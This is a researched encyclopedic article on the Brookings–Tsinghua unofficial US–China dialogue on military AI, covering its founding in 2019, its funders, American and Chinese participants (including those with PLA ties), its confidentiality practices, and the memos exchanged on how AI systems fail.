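# The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on artificial intelligence and international security

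## What the dialogue is and how it began

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue is a series of unofficial meetings between American and Chinese experts on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in war and national security. Two research institutes, the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing, convene the meetings. The first round took place in Beijing in October 2019. Round 14 took place in Munich on February 11 and 12, 2026, according to CISS (2026). The total was still 14 that June, when Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed the series in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

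The hosts use slightly different names for the dialogue. Brookings calls it the "U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and National Security" in Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. CISS writes "international security" instead, and its staff often describe it as a joint research project. The subject has also widened. The early rounds dealt with AI-enabled weapons, while round 14 took up loss of control (when people can no longer direct or oversee an AI system) and the misuse of AI by non-state groups.

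Nearly all the evidence about the dialogue's origins comes from people who run it, attend it or pay for it. They kept the discussions confidential until December 2020. The *South China Morning Post* then covered the dialogue in Zheng's *China-US relations*, which relied on what the two team leaders had written and said.

### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats sort talks between countries into tracks. Track I means official talks between governments. Track II means unofficial talks between experts and former officials. In Track 1.5 talks, serving officials attend in a private capacity alongside outside experts. Both hosts describe their dialogue as Track II, though the label is slightly loose because the two institutes have invited official observers, according to Xiao and Zhu (2024) in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*.

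The main attraction of an unofficial channel is that governments can disown it. If an official suggests a limit on a class of weapons, that is close to an offer, which the other side may accept without giving anything in return and opponents at home may attack. A professor or a retired general can suggest the same limit without committing anyone. R. David Edelman, a technology policy specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who once served in the US government and now takes part in the dialogue, made this case in the Brookings podcast episode *From Geneva* (2026). He said that participants explore ideas for policy rather than policies, and that governments keep "total deniability" about the results and can reject them or adopt only some. He added that unofficial talks are also useful because people in government have no time for "100-hour dialogues, 50-page studies of every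 element".

Private companies develop most AI, which is a further reason to include people from outside government in talks about it. An article in China-US Focus, a website on US–China relations, argues that outside experts can therefore supply knowledge of the technology that an intergovernmental meeting would otherwise lack.

Official talks on AI have produced little by comparison. The two governments held their first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China center and has worked on China policy in government, called the Biden administration's attempt "shambolic" on the same Brookings podcast, because the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda. Hass helps run the unofficial dialogue, so he is not a neutral judge of the official one. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart the talks. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly,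 Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that their September summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement, although US officials had announced plans beforehand for an incident line on AI risk.

Track II also has drawbacks. The distance from government that makes ideas deniable leaves participants with no power to carry them out. Participants may also give too much away. In *Topics for track IIs*, a study of US–China talks on advanced AI, Guest and Williams (2024) warned that participants might spread knowledge of how to build AI systems with greater offensive or dual-use capabilities, or might unintentionally reveal what their own side's systems can do. A dialogue about weapons is exposed to these risks because it is hard to explain how a military system might fail without describing the system.

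### The two hosts

Brookings is a private think tank with many funders, and it states that each publication represents only the views of its authors. Its Foreign Policy program runs the American side of the dialogue. CISS is much younger, founded in November 2018, less than a year before the first round met. It belongs to Tsinghua, one of China's leading state universities. Xiao and Zhu, who both work with the center, also date its research on AI and national security to 2018.

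Each institute chose a prominent former official to lead its team. Fu Ying, the founding chair of CISS, had been China's vice minister of foreign affairs, its ambassador to the Philippines, Australia and the United Kingdom, and chairperson of the foreign affairs committee of the National People's Congress, the Chinese legislature. John Allen, the president of Brookings, was a retired four-star US Marine Corps general who had commanded NATO's force in Afghanistan. Xiao and Zhu mistakenly call him a "retired U.S. Admiral", a rank the Marine Corps does not have.

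### Why military AI, and why in 2019

By 2018, a run of successes in deep learning, the technique of training large artificial neural networks on data, had persuaded many people that AI was advancing faster than expected. The best-known was AlphaGo, a program that beat the strongest human players at the board game Go. Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue while at Brookings, recalled AlphaGo's effect in *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), a public Brookings webinar with members of both teams. People had expected Go to be among the hardest tasks for a machine, he said, so AlphaGo's wins made them worry about what AI might soon do in more dangerous fields.

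Governments were reacting too. In *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, Fu notes that the United States decided in August 2018 to create a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and that China's Ministry of Science and Technology set up a committee on AI governance in February 2019.

Allen described the resulting situation as a security dilemma, a spiral in which steps that one state takes for its own safety look threatening to another, which responds in kind. *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020), a pair of essays, made the dialogue public. In it, Allen wrote that each country was warily watching the other's work on AI-enabled weapons, and that the governments were holding no sustained talks on the subject.

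Faults in the technology itself made this worse. Allen noted that machine-learning systems often fail in ways their makers did not foresee, and that they act so fast that a clash could escalate before anyone intervened. Fu gave the example of another country corrupting the data that a military system learns from. The system may then produce false reconnaissance, and commanders may deploy forces based on it. Nathan Gardels, a co-founder of the Berggruen Institute, which helped fund the dialogue, wrote in *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts* that he was most concerned about how far militaries would let AI into the command and control of nuclear weapons.

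Neither team leader proposed stopping military AI. Fu considered a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons unachievable and the militarization of AI "all but inevitable". She thought it more practical to require that such weapons obey existing international law. The two teams therefore set out to discuss limits on weapons they expected both countries to build.

### From the World Peace Forum to the first round

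Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, gave the fullest account of the founding at the 2025 Brookings webinar. In July 2019 Tsinghua hosted the eighth World Peace Forum, a security conference in Beijing, where CISS organized a special session on AI and its governance with experts from several countries. After the session, people from Brookings asked Fu Ying whether the two sides could hold a US–China dialogue on AI and national security. Xiao recalled that both sides already felt that AI could become a serious threat to peace and that the two leading countries should discuss it. The first round took place that October.

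Others date the beginning earlier. Meserole spoke at the same event of starting "in 2018 or so". Andrew Forrest, the Australian mining magnate whose Minderoo Foundation helps fund the dialogue, traced it to a conversation he had in the second half of the 2010s with "a very senior leader", whom he did not name. These accounts are compatible if Brookings and Minderoo were already considering the idea before anyone proposed it to Fu. But all three people were speaking more than five years after the events they described, and only Xiao gave a month and an occasion for the first approach. The date of the first round is much more certain, since leading figures on both sides give October 2019.

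That round lasted a day, as did each of the two that followed it. Allen listed four subjects that the teams worked through in these first three meetings:

- whether some targets or places should be off limits to AI-enabled weapons
- how proportionality (the rule that the harm an attack does to civilians must not be excessive for its military gain) and human oversight could prevent unintended escalation
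- whether there should be limits on the data used to train such weapons, and an agreement not to corrupt each other's data
- what part the two countries should play in building international norms

The agenda was ambitious for three days of talks, but Allen's expectations were more modest. He wrote that both sides agreed at the outset that the talks would be valuable mainly for understanding how the other side makes decisions about AI-enabled weapons. They would look for common norms "if possible".

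### What the founders wanted

Meserole gave two reasons for starting the dialogue. The more immediate was fear of an arms race between countries that were not talking. When one state invests heavily in a new technology with military uses, a rival that cannot tell what the spending is for may spend in turn, and the build-up can eventually push both into a conflict that neither wanted. At the time, talk of an AI arms race was common in both capitals, trust was low, and the two sides communicated very little about AI. A regular channel would at least let each side explain its intentions and how it understood the technology.

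Whether there was an AI arms race is open to dispute. Jacquelyn Schneider, a war games specialist at Stanford's Hoover Institution who designs scenarios for the dialogue, said at the webinar that much AI development is not an arms race. In her summary of the political science, an arms race involves technology that makes states less sure of each other's intentions or more inclined to attack. Meserole's argument holds fairly well despite this objection, because he hoped the talks would reduce this uncertainty about intentions.

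His other reason was that useful norms on nuclear weapons, he argued, had formed first between two powers and then spread to other countries. If that pattern held for AI, the quickest route to a global rule was to begin with the two countries investing most in the technology. Meserole granted that AI differs from nuclear weapons in many ways. Fu, discussing a book by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, relays their point that making a weapon leaves physical traces, whereas people can develop AI software on any networked computer, which makes inspection very difficult. Private companies also lead the field. The nuclear precedent is therefore a reason for Washington and Beijing to talk first, but it is weaker grounds for expecting that they could check each other's compliance or that their agreement would bind everyone who matters.

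The Chinese aims, as Xiao described them, overlapped with Meserole's. CISS wanted a channel of communication, mutual understanding and trust, and fewer misreadings between the two countries. The teams therefore tried to identify the risks of AI, to reach some consensus on rules for its military use and, later, to clarify what each side meant by its terms. Xiao also thought researchers should do the preparatory work because their governments might not be ready to discuss military AI directly.

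She said in 2025 that the dialogue had met its original objectives, including trust "among our experts," but admitted that tension between the two countries had limited progress. A year later, Edelman said on the Brookings podcast that the dialogue operates in a context of mutual interest and that the governments do not trust each other. Experts who meet year after year can come to trust one another even if their governments do not, but the value of that trust depends on whether anyone in government listens to them.

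### Money and leadership

Two private foundations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, paid for the early work. Berggruen is a Los Angeles think tank, and Gardels edits its magazine, *Noema*, which published the 2020 essays. Minderoo is Forrest's philanthropy. Fu and Allen listed both as organizers of the first three rounds alongside Brookings and CISS, which suggests that they did more than provide money. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, a commentary from April 2024, still named both as funders.

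Who funds the dialogue now is less clear. Opening the January 2025 webinar, the head of the American team thanked only Minderoo and said the dialogue would not be possible without its support. CISS's notice of round 14 lists the two hosts but no funder.

Forrest's idea of what the money is for goes beyond what the experts say they are doing. He summed it up at the Brookings webinar as "no harm to citizens". He thinks military AI could make it possible to target the leaders who choose war and spare the civilians who usually die in it. He also thinks leaders who knew they would be the first targets would hesitate to start a war, much as nuclear weapons have made them hesitate. In the same speech, he warned that machines decide without empathy and that their decisions can be "absolute rubbish", so he wants people to keep the authority to decide.

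Forrest's concern for civilians is also part of the dialogue, whose early agenda included off-limits targets. His hope for precise weapons is harder to reconcile with Fu's views. Fu had written in 2020 that it was uncertain whether existing AI could reliably tell military from civilian targets or keep damage within bounds. Some strategists would also see a threat to an enemy's leadership as a reason for that enemy to strike early. When Brookings introduced Forrest, it reminded the audience that it is independent and that speakers express only their own views. Neither team includes his theory of deterrence in its stated aims.

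The leadership has changed on both sides. Allen left Brookings in 2022. The American team is now led by Colin Kahl, a Stanford professor who was under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration. In January 2025 he said he had led it "for the past couple of years", which puts his start at around 2023. The meetings continued through the change, and 11 had taken place by the time he spoke. In Beijing, Fu is now founding chair of CISS, and the center's director, Da Wei, spoke alongside Kahl at round 13 in November 2025, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025). That notice wrongly describes Kahl as a former deputy secretary of defense, the second-highest post in the Pentagon.

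### Other US–China dialogues on AI

Several other unofficial dialogues cover similar ground and are easily confused with this one. The Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (CPIFA), a body for unofficial diplomacy, runs a "China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue". Its third meeting, held by video in February 2025, covered AI governance in general (CPIFA, *The Third Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue*, 2025). The American co-chairs were Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary. Executives from Chinese AI companies also took part. One of the Chinese experts, Xue Lan, is a dean at Tsinghua, so a report that mentions the university is not necessarily about the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue.

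CISS also held an online Track II dialogue with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, in April 2025 on competition in AI and the spread of AI to developing countries, according to CISS (2025). CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes China–Europe Track II Dialogue* (2026) describes four meetings with European experts that it held with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue in 2024 and 2025. The China-U.S. Green Fund runs a separate, longer-running series on the digital economy with an American partner, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. The eighth meeting in that series produced the committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025).

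The most similar dialogue met in Thailand in May 2024, at about the same time as the official talks in Geneva. One participant was Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* does not name the organizers, but several details suggest they were not Brookings and CISS. The series already existed when someone proposed AI as a topic in about 2018, and in Thailand the participants were finishing standards for testing military AI, including rules for investigating accidents.

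A white paper on the same subject appeared that December, after nearly two years of unofficial talks among American, Chinese, Indian and European experts. It too calls for standards for investigating serious incidents. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarizes the white paper and refers readers to another organization, INHR, for the full text. INHR is therefore the most likely organizer of the Thailand meeting, although neither CNAS nor DefenseScoop says so.

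An anonymous participant in the Thailand talks told DefenseScoop that AI would probably not have been on the agenda when Biden and Xi met in November 2023 "had it not been for Track 2 dialogues". Any such influence on the two governments is hard to attribute to the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue alone, because at least one other group was discussing military AI with Chinese experts in the same years and briefing officials about it.

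## Who takes part

A round brings together between 30 and a little over 40 people from both sides. CISS reported more than 30 participants at round 10 in Bali in June 2024 (CISS, 2024), more than 30 at round 11 in Venice that October (CISS, 2024), nearly 40 at round 12 (CISS, 2025), more than 30 at round 13, and over 40 at round 14. These totals do not separate Americans from Chinese, or experts from support staff.

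Neither host appears to have published a full attendance list for any round. Most of the public names come from CISS's notices, which mention speakers and session chairs, and from Brookings's January 2025 webinar. They give a fair idea of the kinds of people who take part, but even the most detailed notice, for round 10, names only 13 of the 30 or more participants.

Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) describes both groups as "national security technology experts". Far more of the publicly named participants work on national security than on technology.

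### The American team

Brookings credits its glossary to "the U.S. experts involved" without naming them, although it names the staff who coordinated, edited and designed the publication. Much of the public information about the American team therefore comes from its Chinese counterpart.

| Name | Post | Recorded part in the dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Colin Kahl | Stanford professor and Brookings scholar; former under secretary of defense for policy | Heads the team; spoke at rounds 10, 11 and 13 |
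| Ryan Hass | Director of Brookings' China center; former official | Chaired sessions at rounds 10 and 11; closing remarks at round 12 |
| R. David Edelman | Director of a technology and national security project at MIT; nonresident Brookings fellow; former official | Spoke at round 10 |
| Cecilia Rouse | President of Brookings | Spoke at round 12 |
| Chris Meserole | Executive director of the Frontier Model Forum; formerly at Brookings | Helped set up the dialogue; had joined 11 rounds by January 2025 |
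| Jacquelyn Schneider | Fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution | Ran the crisis simulation at round 10 |
| Melanie Sisson | Fellow at Brookings | Chaired the session on advanced AI risks at round 11 |
| Tom Stefanick | Visiting scholar at Brookings | Chaired the scenario exercise at round 12 |
| Tucker Hamilton | Former chief of AI test and operations, US Air Force | Co-chaired the terminology session at round 12 |
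| Jackie Kerr | Senior research fellow, US National Defense University | Co-chaired the terminology session at round 10 |
| Michael Sellitto | Head of geopolitics and security at Anthropic, an AI company | Spoke in two sessions at round 10; chaired one at round 12 |

Former officials lead the team. Kahl held one of the Pentagon's most senior policy jobs. Edelman said on the Brookings podcast in July 2026 that Hass had "functionally" run Xi Jinping's most recent state visit to the United States. Edelman spent years on a United Nations group of governmental experts on cybersecurity, which he said worked much like a Track II dialogue.

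People with this background know what a busy official can use, but their experience does not give them a say in current policy. Hass said he had heard skepticism about Track II both while he was in government and after he left. Edelman replied that a Track II dialogue can never have more access than official talks and can at most contribute better ideas.

The scholars on the team mostly study war, strategy and technology policy. Schneider, for example, studies how technology and political psychology affect national security, and is particularly interested in cybersecurity and autonomous systems. The categories overlap, since Kahl is also a professor and Meserole has moved from a think tank to the Frontier Model Forum, a body that leading AI developers set up to work on safety.

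At least three of the named Americans have direct military ties. Hamilton ran AI testing for the Air Force. Schneider was an Air Force officer, first on active duty and later as a reservist, according to her Hoover Institution biography. Kerr works at the National Defense University, a Department of Defense institution in Washington, and took part in round 10 while on its staff.

Kahl said in the Brookings webinar that the dialogue had kept "consistent teams". That seems true of a small core. Edelman has taken part for about seven years, and Hass is named in the notices of three successive rounds. The specialists outside this core seem to change with the agenda, but it is hard to say how much because so few names are public.

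### The Chinese team

The Chinese side is easier to describe because CISS published a list. *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), the Chinese half of the glossary project, ends with a list of the 14 members of the CISS working group that wrote it. In the table below, "2024 list" refers to this document.

| Name | Post | Recorded part in the dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Fu Ying | Founding chair of CISS; former vice foreign minister | Spoke at round 12 |
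| Da Wei | Director of CISS | Spoke at round 13 |
| Xiao Qian | Deputy director of CISS | Spoke or chaired at rounds 10, 11 and 12; 2024 list |
| Chen Qi | Deputy director of CISS; professor of international relations | Closing remarks at rounds 10 and 12; 2024 list |
| Sun Chenghao | Fellow at CISS | Spoke at round 10; 2024 list |
| Dong Ting | Fellow at CISS | Co-chaired the terminology session at round 10; 2024 list |
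| Lu Chuanying | Professor at Tongji University; nonresident fellow at CISS | Spoke at round 10; 2024 list |
| Li Qiang | Director of the Military Law Institute, China University of Political Science and Law | Chaired a session at round 10; 2024 list |
| Qi Haotian | Assistant professor at Peking University | 2024 list |
| Liu Chong | Institute director at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) | Spoke at round 10 |
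| Xue Lan | Dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance | Gave a dinner talk at round 12 |
| Zhu Qichao | Professor at the National University of Defense Technology | 2024 list only |
| Xie Haibin | Professor at the National University of Defense Technology | 2024 list only |
| Xu Weidi | Retired senior colonel; formerly at the PLA's National Defense University | 2024 list only |
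| Zhang Ling | Retired senior colonel; formerly at the PLA's National Defense University | 2024 list only |

Half of the 14 people on the 2024 list worked at CISS. They include a project manager, Zheng Lefeng, and two research assistants, Zhang Ding and Liu Yuan, whom the table leaves out. Three more came from civilian universities, including Li Qiang, whose institute has "military" in its name but is part of a civilian law school. The remaining four have ties to the PLA.

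Fu was the only former senior official among the Chinese participants CISS named at rounds 10 to 14. Most of the others are academics, and some joined well after the start. Dong, who studies nontraditional security, told the Brookings webinar that she became directly involved in 2023, through the terminology group. Lu, a cybersecurity specialist, was at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies when he spoke at round 10 in June 2024, but the list from that August gives his affiliation as Tongji University.

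Much of the same group was still active in 2026. *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a CISS report on the misuse of AI by non-state groups, drew on discussions in Munich that February, including round 14. Its six contributors were Lu, Xiao, Sun, Li, Qi and Zheng. The June 2026 report by Xiao and colleagues contains essays by four of the six and one by Dong.

Xiao told the webinar that CISS had also built up a pool of Chinese experts who could not attend every meeting but contributed "one way or another" and met among themselves to discuss new developments in military AI. The automated transcript is unclear on the pool's size, giving both "nearly 30" and "more than 20". Apart from Zheng and the two assistants, the public documents on the dialogue name 15 Chinese participants. If all 15 belong to the pool, between a quarter and a half of its members remain unnamed.

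A seminar that CISS held in May 2026 gives some idea of which experts the center can call on. CISS's *The 99th Security and Strategy Seminar* (2026) describes a discussion of frontier AI risks and US–China cooperation. Xiao chaired it, and the guests included experts from the PLA's National Defense University, Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. The seminar was not a round of the dialogue, and CISS did not say whether any of the guests belonged to the project's pool.

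### What "PLA-linked" means

Four of the 14 people who wrote the Chinese team's 2024 glossary had worked, or still worked, for PLA universities. Calling the team PLA-linked is accurate in that sense, but the public record does not support stronger claims, such as that the PLA sends a delegation.

Zhu Qichao and Xie Haibin held posts at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) when the list came out. NUDT, the PLA's main university for science and engineering, trains officers and does military research. Zhu directed its Institute for Defense Technology and Strategic Studies, and Xie taught in its department of intelligent science and technology. CISS listed no military rank for either of them, so it is unclear whether they were serving officers or civilian staff.

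In February 2015 the US Commerce Department put NUDT on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed organizations. The department believed that supercomputers NUDT had built with American parts were being used in nuclear explosive activities. Technical know-how can count as an export, so an American company has reason to be careful about what its employees tell NUDT's staff, though the listing does not forbid Americans to talk to them about published work.

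Xu Weidi and Zhang Ling are retired senior colonels, a PLA rank between colonel and major general. Both worked at the National Defense University, the PLA's top school for senior officers, which has the same English name as Kerr's employer in Washington. Xu was a research fellow at the university's Institute for Strategic Studies, and Zhang was an associate professor at its National Security College. In the Chinese version of the list, CISS (2024) gave the same former posts but left out their ranks.

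The list covers a working group on terminology and does not show who attended which round. None of the four appears in CISS's notices for rounds 10 to 14, but this is weak evidence that they stayed away, because the notices leave out most participants. At least one retired officer may have done more than define terms. At the Brookings webinar, Lu thanked several people for their help with the crisis scenarios, including someone the automated transcript calls a "senior counsel", which may well be an error for "senior colonel".

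These people do not speak for the PLA. When a journalist at the webinar asked how the two countries' approaches to military AI differed, Schneider replied that nobody in the dialogue could speak directly for either side's military. Kerr, Hamilton and Schneider are comparable members of the American team. Having such members on both sides helps the dialogue, because people who have worked inside armed forces can better judge whether a proposed limit would work in practice.

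The focus on the PLA can also obscure other links to the Chinese state. Liu Chong works for CICIR, a Beijing think tank that Western analysts generally regard as an arm of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. In a round 10 session with Sun and Sellitto, he spoke about the official US–China talks on AI.

### Too few engineers

Some of the criticism of who attends comes from within the Chinese team. Sun Chenghao, the CISS fellow, wrote *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (Xu and Sun, 2024) with Xu Yanzi of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank in Washington. They said that most participants in recent Track II talks on AI were foreign-policy and military professionals, and that few were technical experts or came from industry. They did not single out this dialogue.

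Xu and Sun worried that a group of security specialists would treat AI as a geopolitical problem and neglect the technical side of making it safe. Scientists and company staff know how developers build and deploy AI systems, so they can spot faults and work on fixing them. Xu and Sun also thought scientists would make the talks less political, because they could focus on shared technical goals such as safety benchmarks and testing protocols. They suggested joint research on problems such as algorithmic bias and deepfakes.

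Lu made a related argument at the webinar, drawing on his work on cyberspace. He said governments had spent a long time discussing norms of responsible behavior online but, without the technology to verify compliance, ended up accusing one another of breaking them. He saw the growing attention to AI safety as a better start, because the subject is more technical and neither country wants AI to get out of control.

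In a dialogue about war, military participants can be considered technical experts of a kind. Someone like Hamilton or Li is as relevant as a software engineer to the question of whether a commander would have time to override a targeting system, or whether a weapon can comply with the laws of war. The case for counting them as technical experts was stronger when the agenda was mainly weapons. Round 14 covered loss of control and AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. On those subjects, a career in defense policy is a poor substitute for experience training and testing advanced models.

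Li's work shows how a team's make-up can affect its results. He is the sole author of CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), which defines loss of control. In it, he presents the views of Chinese technical and policy bodies and proposes adapting two tests that international law uses to decide whether a state controls an armed group. An engineer would be unlikely to think of this comparison. It may help diplomats decide who is responsible for an AI system, but it offers no way to detect a loss of control.

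Adding engineers could also cause problems if only one side did it. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame such a mismatch for the poor results of the official talks in Geneva in May 2024. By their account, the United States sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign-policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. They want both governments to send senior officials and technical experts. The same reasoning suggests that an unofficial dialogue needs people on each side who can follow the other's technical arguments.

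Xu and Sun published their criticism on June 5, 2024, and round 10 of the dialogue opened 11 days later. Sellitto of Anthropic gave talks in two sessions of that round, one of them alongside Sun. He returned for round 12 the following February to chair the session on sorting AI risks into levels. The article is unlikely to have prompted his first invitation, since it came out so soon before round 10, but an employee of a leading AI company was taking part by the middle of 2024.

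This is limited progress. Sellitto is the only company employee CISS named at any of the last five rounds, and he works in policy rather than engineering. CISS named no company staff at round 11. It named only two people at round 13 and nobody at round 14, so engineers may have attended without any public record.

The gap is wider on the Chinese side, where CISS named no company employees. At round 10, the session on the prospects of AI companies in the two countries paired Sellitto with Lu, who studies cyberspace governance at a university. Xie is the only person on the 2024 list with a post in a technical department, and his department belongs to the PLA. Executives from Chinese companies have joined a separate Track II dialogue that CPIFA runs. They may be more reluctant to attend one about weapons, because visible involvement in military AI could expose their companies to American sanctions.

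On the public evidence, Xu and Sun's complaint still applies to this dialogue. Xiao's wider pool may supply some of the missing expertise in private, as the guest list for the May 2026 seminar suggests. But a team benefits less from advice before it travels than from having someone at the table who can answer an unexpected technical question.

### The risk of disclosing too much

Bringing in more engineers would increase the danger of leaks. Guest and Williams, who work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, warned of leaks in AI dialogues generally. They mention the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue only in a footnote.

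They describe two ways participants might reveal capabilities. Someone might do so deliberately, believing that openness builds trust, even though their government would object. Or it might happen by accident, because some subjects are hard to discuss without giving hints. For example, a participant who explains which areas of research a company is paying for also reveals something about what that company can do.

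A rival that learned the other country was strong in AI-enabled cyber defense could invest in more sophisticated attacks or compete in another field. If it learned that the AI systems running a power grid were fragile, it would know where to strike. Even accurate information about military strength can be harmful, because a rival that is more certain of what it faces may take bolder hostile actions.

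Talk about safety can do harm. Guest and Williams cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. This makes the model easier to steer and so reduces some risks, but it also makes the model more useful, including for military purposes. They are less sure that disclosure would speed up an AI race, because formal models of such races give conflicting results on whether disclosure makes them more dangerous.

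Their remedy is to choose topics that they think participants can discuss at low risk, including how to organize safety testing, which red lines AI developers should not cross, and how catastrophic accidents or misuse might happen. Much of the dialogue's recent agenda fits this list. Its sessions on loss of control, levels of risk and misuse by non-state groups cover dangers that participants can describe without explaining what either military has built. The exercise at round 12 was more sensitive, because it dealt with the use of AI in command and decision-making systems.

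The glossaries are probably the safest part of the work, because most of the material in them was already public. The American experts took their definitions from government publications where they could, and the Chinese group relied heavily on published dictionaries, national standards and official papers.

Including company employees is harder because their knowledge is more recent and less likely to be public. Guest and Williams note that AI developers might hesitate to send staff to Track II meetings for fear that they would reveal the company's internal progress. So the people who could best answer Xu and Sun's criticism are also those who could reveal the most. If the Chinese experts include staff from NUDT, an American engineer would have to be even more careful.

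Anthropic has attended the talks but has not opened its systems to China. In April 2026 the company announced that a new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and it kept the model from general release. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a request for access from a Chinese think tank, which they do not name.

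There is no public evidence that anyone has disclosed sensitive information in this dialogue, but the discussions are private, so outsiders have little means of checking. Attending a meeting might also make a participant an easier target for espionage, which Guest and Williams left out of their study. That risk depends on who attends and what they know, so choosing topics carefully would not remove it.

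## How a meeting is run: private rules, memos and crisis scenarios

Meserole said at the 2025 Brookings webinar that the two teams agreed explicitly at the start not to make the dialogue very public. He thought an informal, private setting took pressure off the conversation and helped build trust.

Fu and Allen published their essays on the dialogue on December 17, 2020, less than 14 months after Round 1 met on October 23, 2019. The next day, experts from both institutes presented preliminary results at a Tsinghua forum, according to CISS (2022), and Zheng reported Fu's speech there. Meserole recalled a longer gap, of "a few years," before the teams published anything about the dialogue. He may have been counting from 2018, when by his account the work began, or thinking of fuller documents than the essays, which gave only the agenda and some points of agreement. CISS published an interim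 report in April 2024, and the glossaries followed that August.

Another reason the teams worked quietly, according to Brookings's April 2024 commentary, was to help the two governments gain the confidence to discuss these questions directly. The idea seems to be that officials would be more willing to hold such talks if experts had already done so without a public quarrel.

Neither host appears to have published the rules, so it is unclear whether the dialogue follows the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard as long as they do not say who said it. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for people who organize unofficial talks on AI safety, recommends this kind of confidentiality because it lets people speak freely. The guide is less definite about hiding who attends, since anonymity makes it easier for some people to come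 but can make the talks less credible. It suggests announcing only some of the names as one compromise.

CISS's *Interim Report* (2024) lists 17 members of the Chinese team and adds that a few "important team members" prefer not to be identified. The list leaves out Zhu Qichao and Xie Haibin of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, although CISS credited both men as glossary authors four months later. Zhu's role was already public. CISS had called him the Chinese project lead in its notice of round 6, and he helped close round 8. The list also includes people who did not work on the glossary, such as Liu Wei, who runs a human–computer interaction laboratory at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. The Chinese team has therefore had somewhat more technical expertise than its glossary group suggests.

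The organizers of the digital economy dialogue behind the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) disclose more. Their discussions are also off the record, but they publish a list of delegates and the recommendations that both sides accept. Military AI is more sensitive, and some people might stay away if their names were public. Even so, the comparison suggests that the Brookings–Tsinghua hosts could keep what people say private while telling outsiders more about what the group concluded.

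### Sessions, dinners and neutral venues

According to Xiao and Zhu, the hosts consult each other to decide the venue, topics, format and participants, and they choose third countries for in-person meetings. A round usually opens with remarks from senior figures, followed by about three themed sessions and closing remarks. Members of both teams chair the sessions, sometimes jointly.

Meserole thought the time between sessions mattered too. He said that dinners and side conversations sounded basic but were "incredibly powerful" in building trust. The teams had met twice in person, in Beijing and Munich, before the pandemic forced the next four rounds online, and he considered the relationships formed early on a real advantage. Some dinners also have a program. CISS reported that at round 12, Xue Lan described China's AI sector over dinner and took questions.

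Guest and colleagues also recommend social time, but they caution that participants should understand how little influence their counterparts may have. Otherwise, participants will feel misled when an institution acts against the views its own expert expressed. For example, an American who argues for restraint over dinner cannot stop Washington from announcing new export controls the following week.

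They also suggest that organizers avoid dwelling on military uses of AI, because people tend to think of national security as a contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue does the opposite. Their advice was meant for talks among technical experts about accidents with very advanced AI, so it does not transfer directly. But a dialogue about weapons faces the same problem, which helps explain why the two teams did not rely on ordinary discussion alone.

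### Memos on how AI fails

Before the first few rounds, the two teams exchanged memos explaining how each understood various topics. Meserole thought the memos on how AI systems fail were the most valuable.

His argument is about what each side believes about the other. Suppose country A is deciding how long to test an AI-enabled weapon before giving it to its forces. It thinks country B does not understand how such systems fail and will deploy its own as soon as they seem to work. A then sees each month of testing as a month in which B gets ahead, so it is tempted to test less. If B believes the same about A, it is tempted too. Both may end up with unreliable weapons, although each would have preferred to test properly if it had expected the other to.

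An exchange of memos can correct the belief that triggers this. Once A's experts have read an accurate account of the dangers by B's experts, it is harder for anyone in A to argue that B is unaware of them and that caution is therefore pointless. Meserole said the teams had successfully countered some such arguments from people who wanted to rush out military AI. He did not say who those people were or whether any of them changed their plans.

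Guest and colleagues argue for publishing a summary after a meeting for a similar reason. If people in both countries see that experts on each side are worried, they have less reason to skip safety measures for fear that the other country won't take them. The memos were private, so they could have this effect only on the participants and anyone they briefed.

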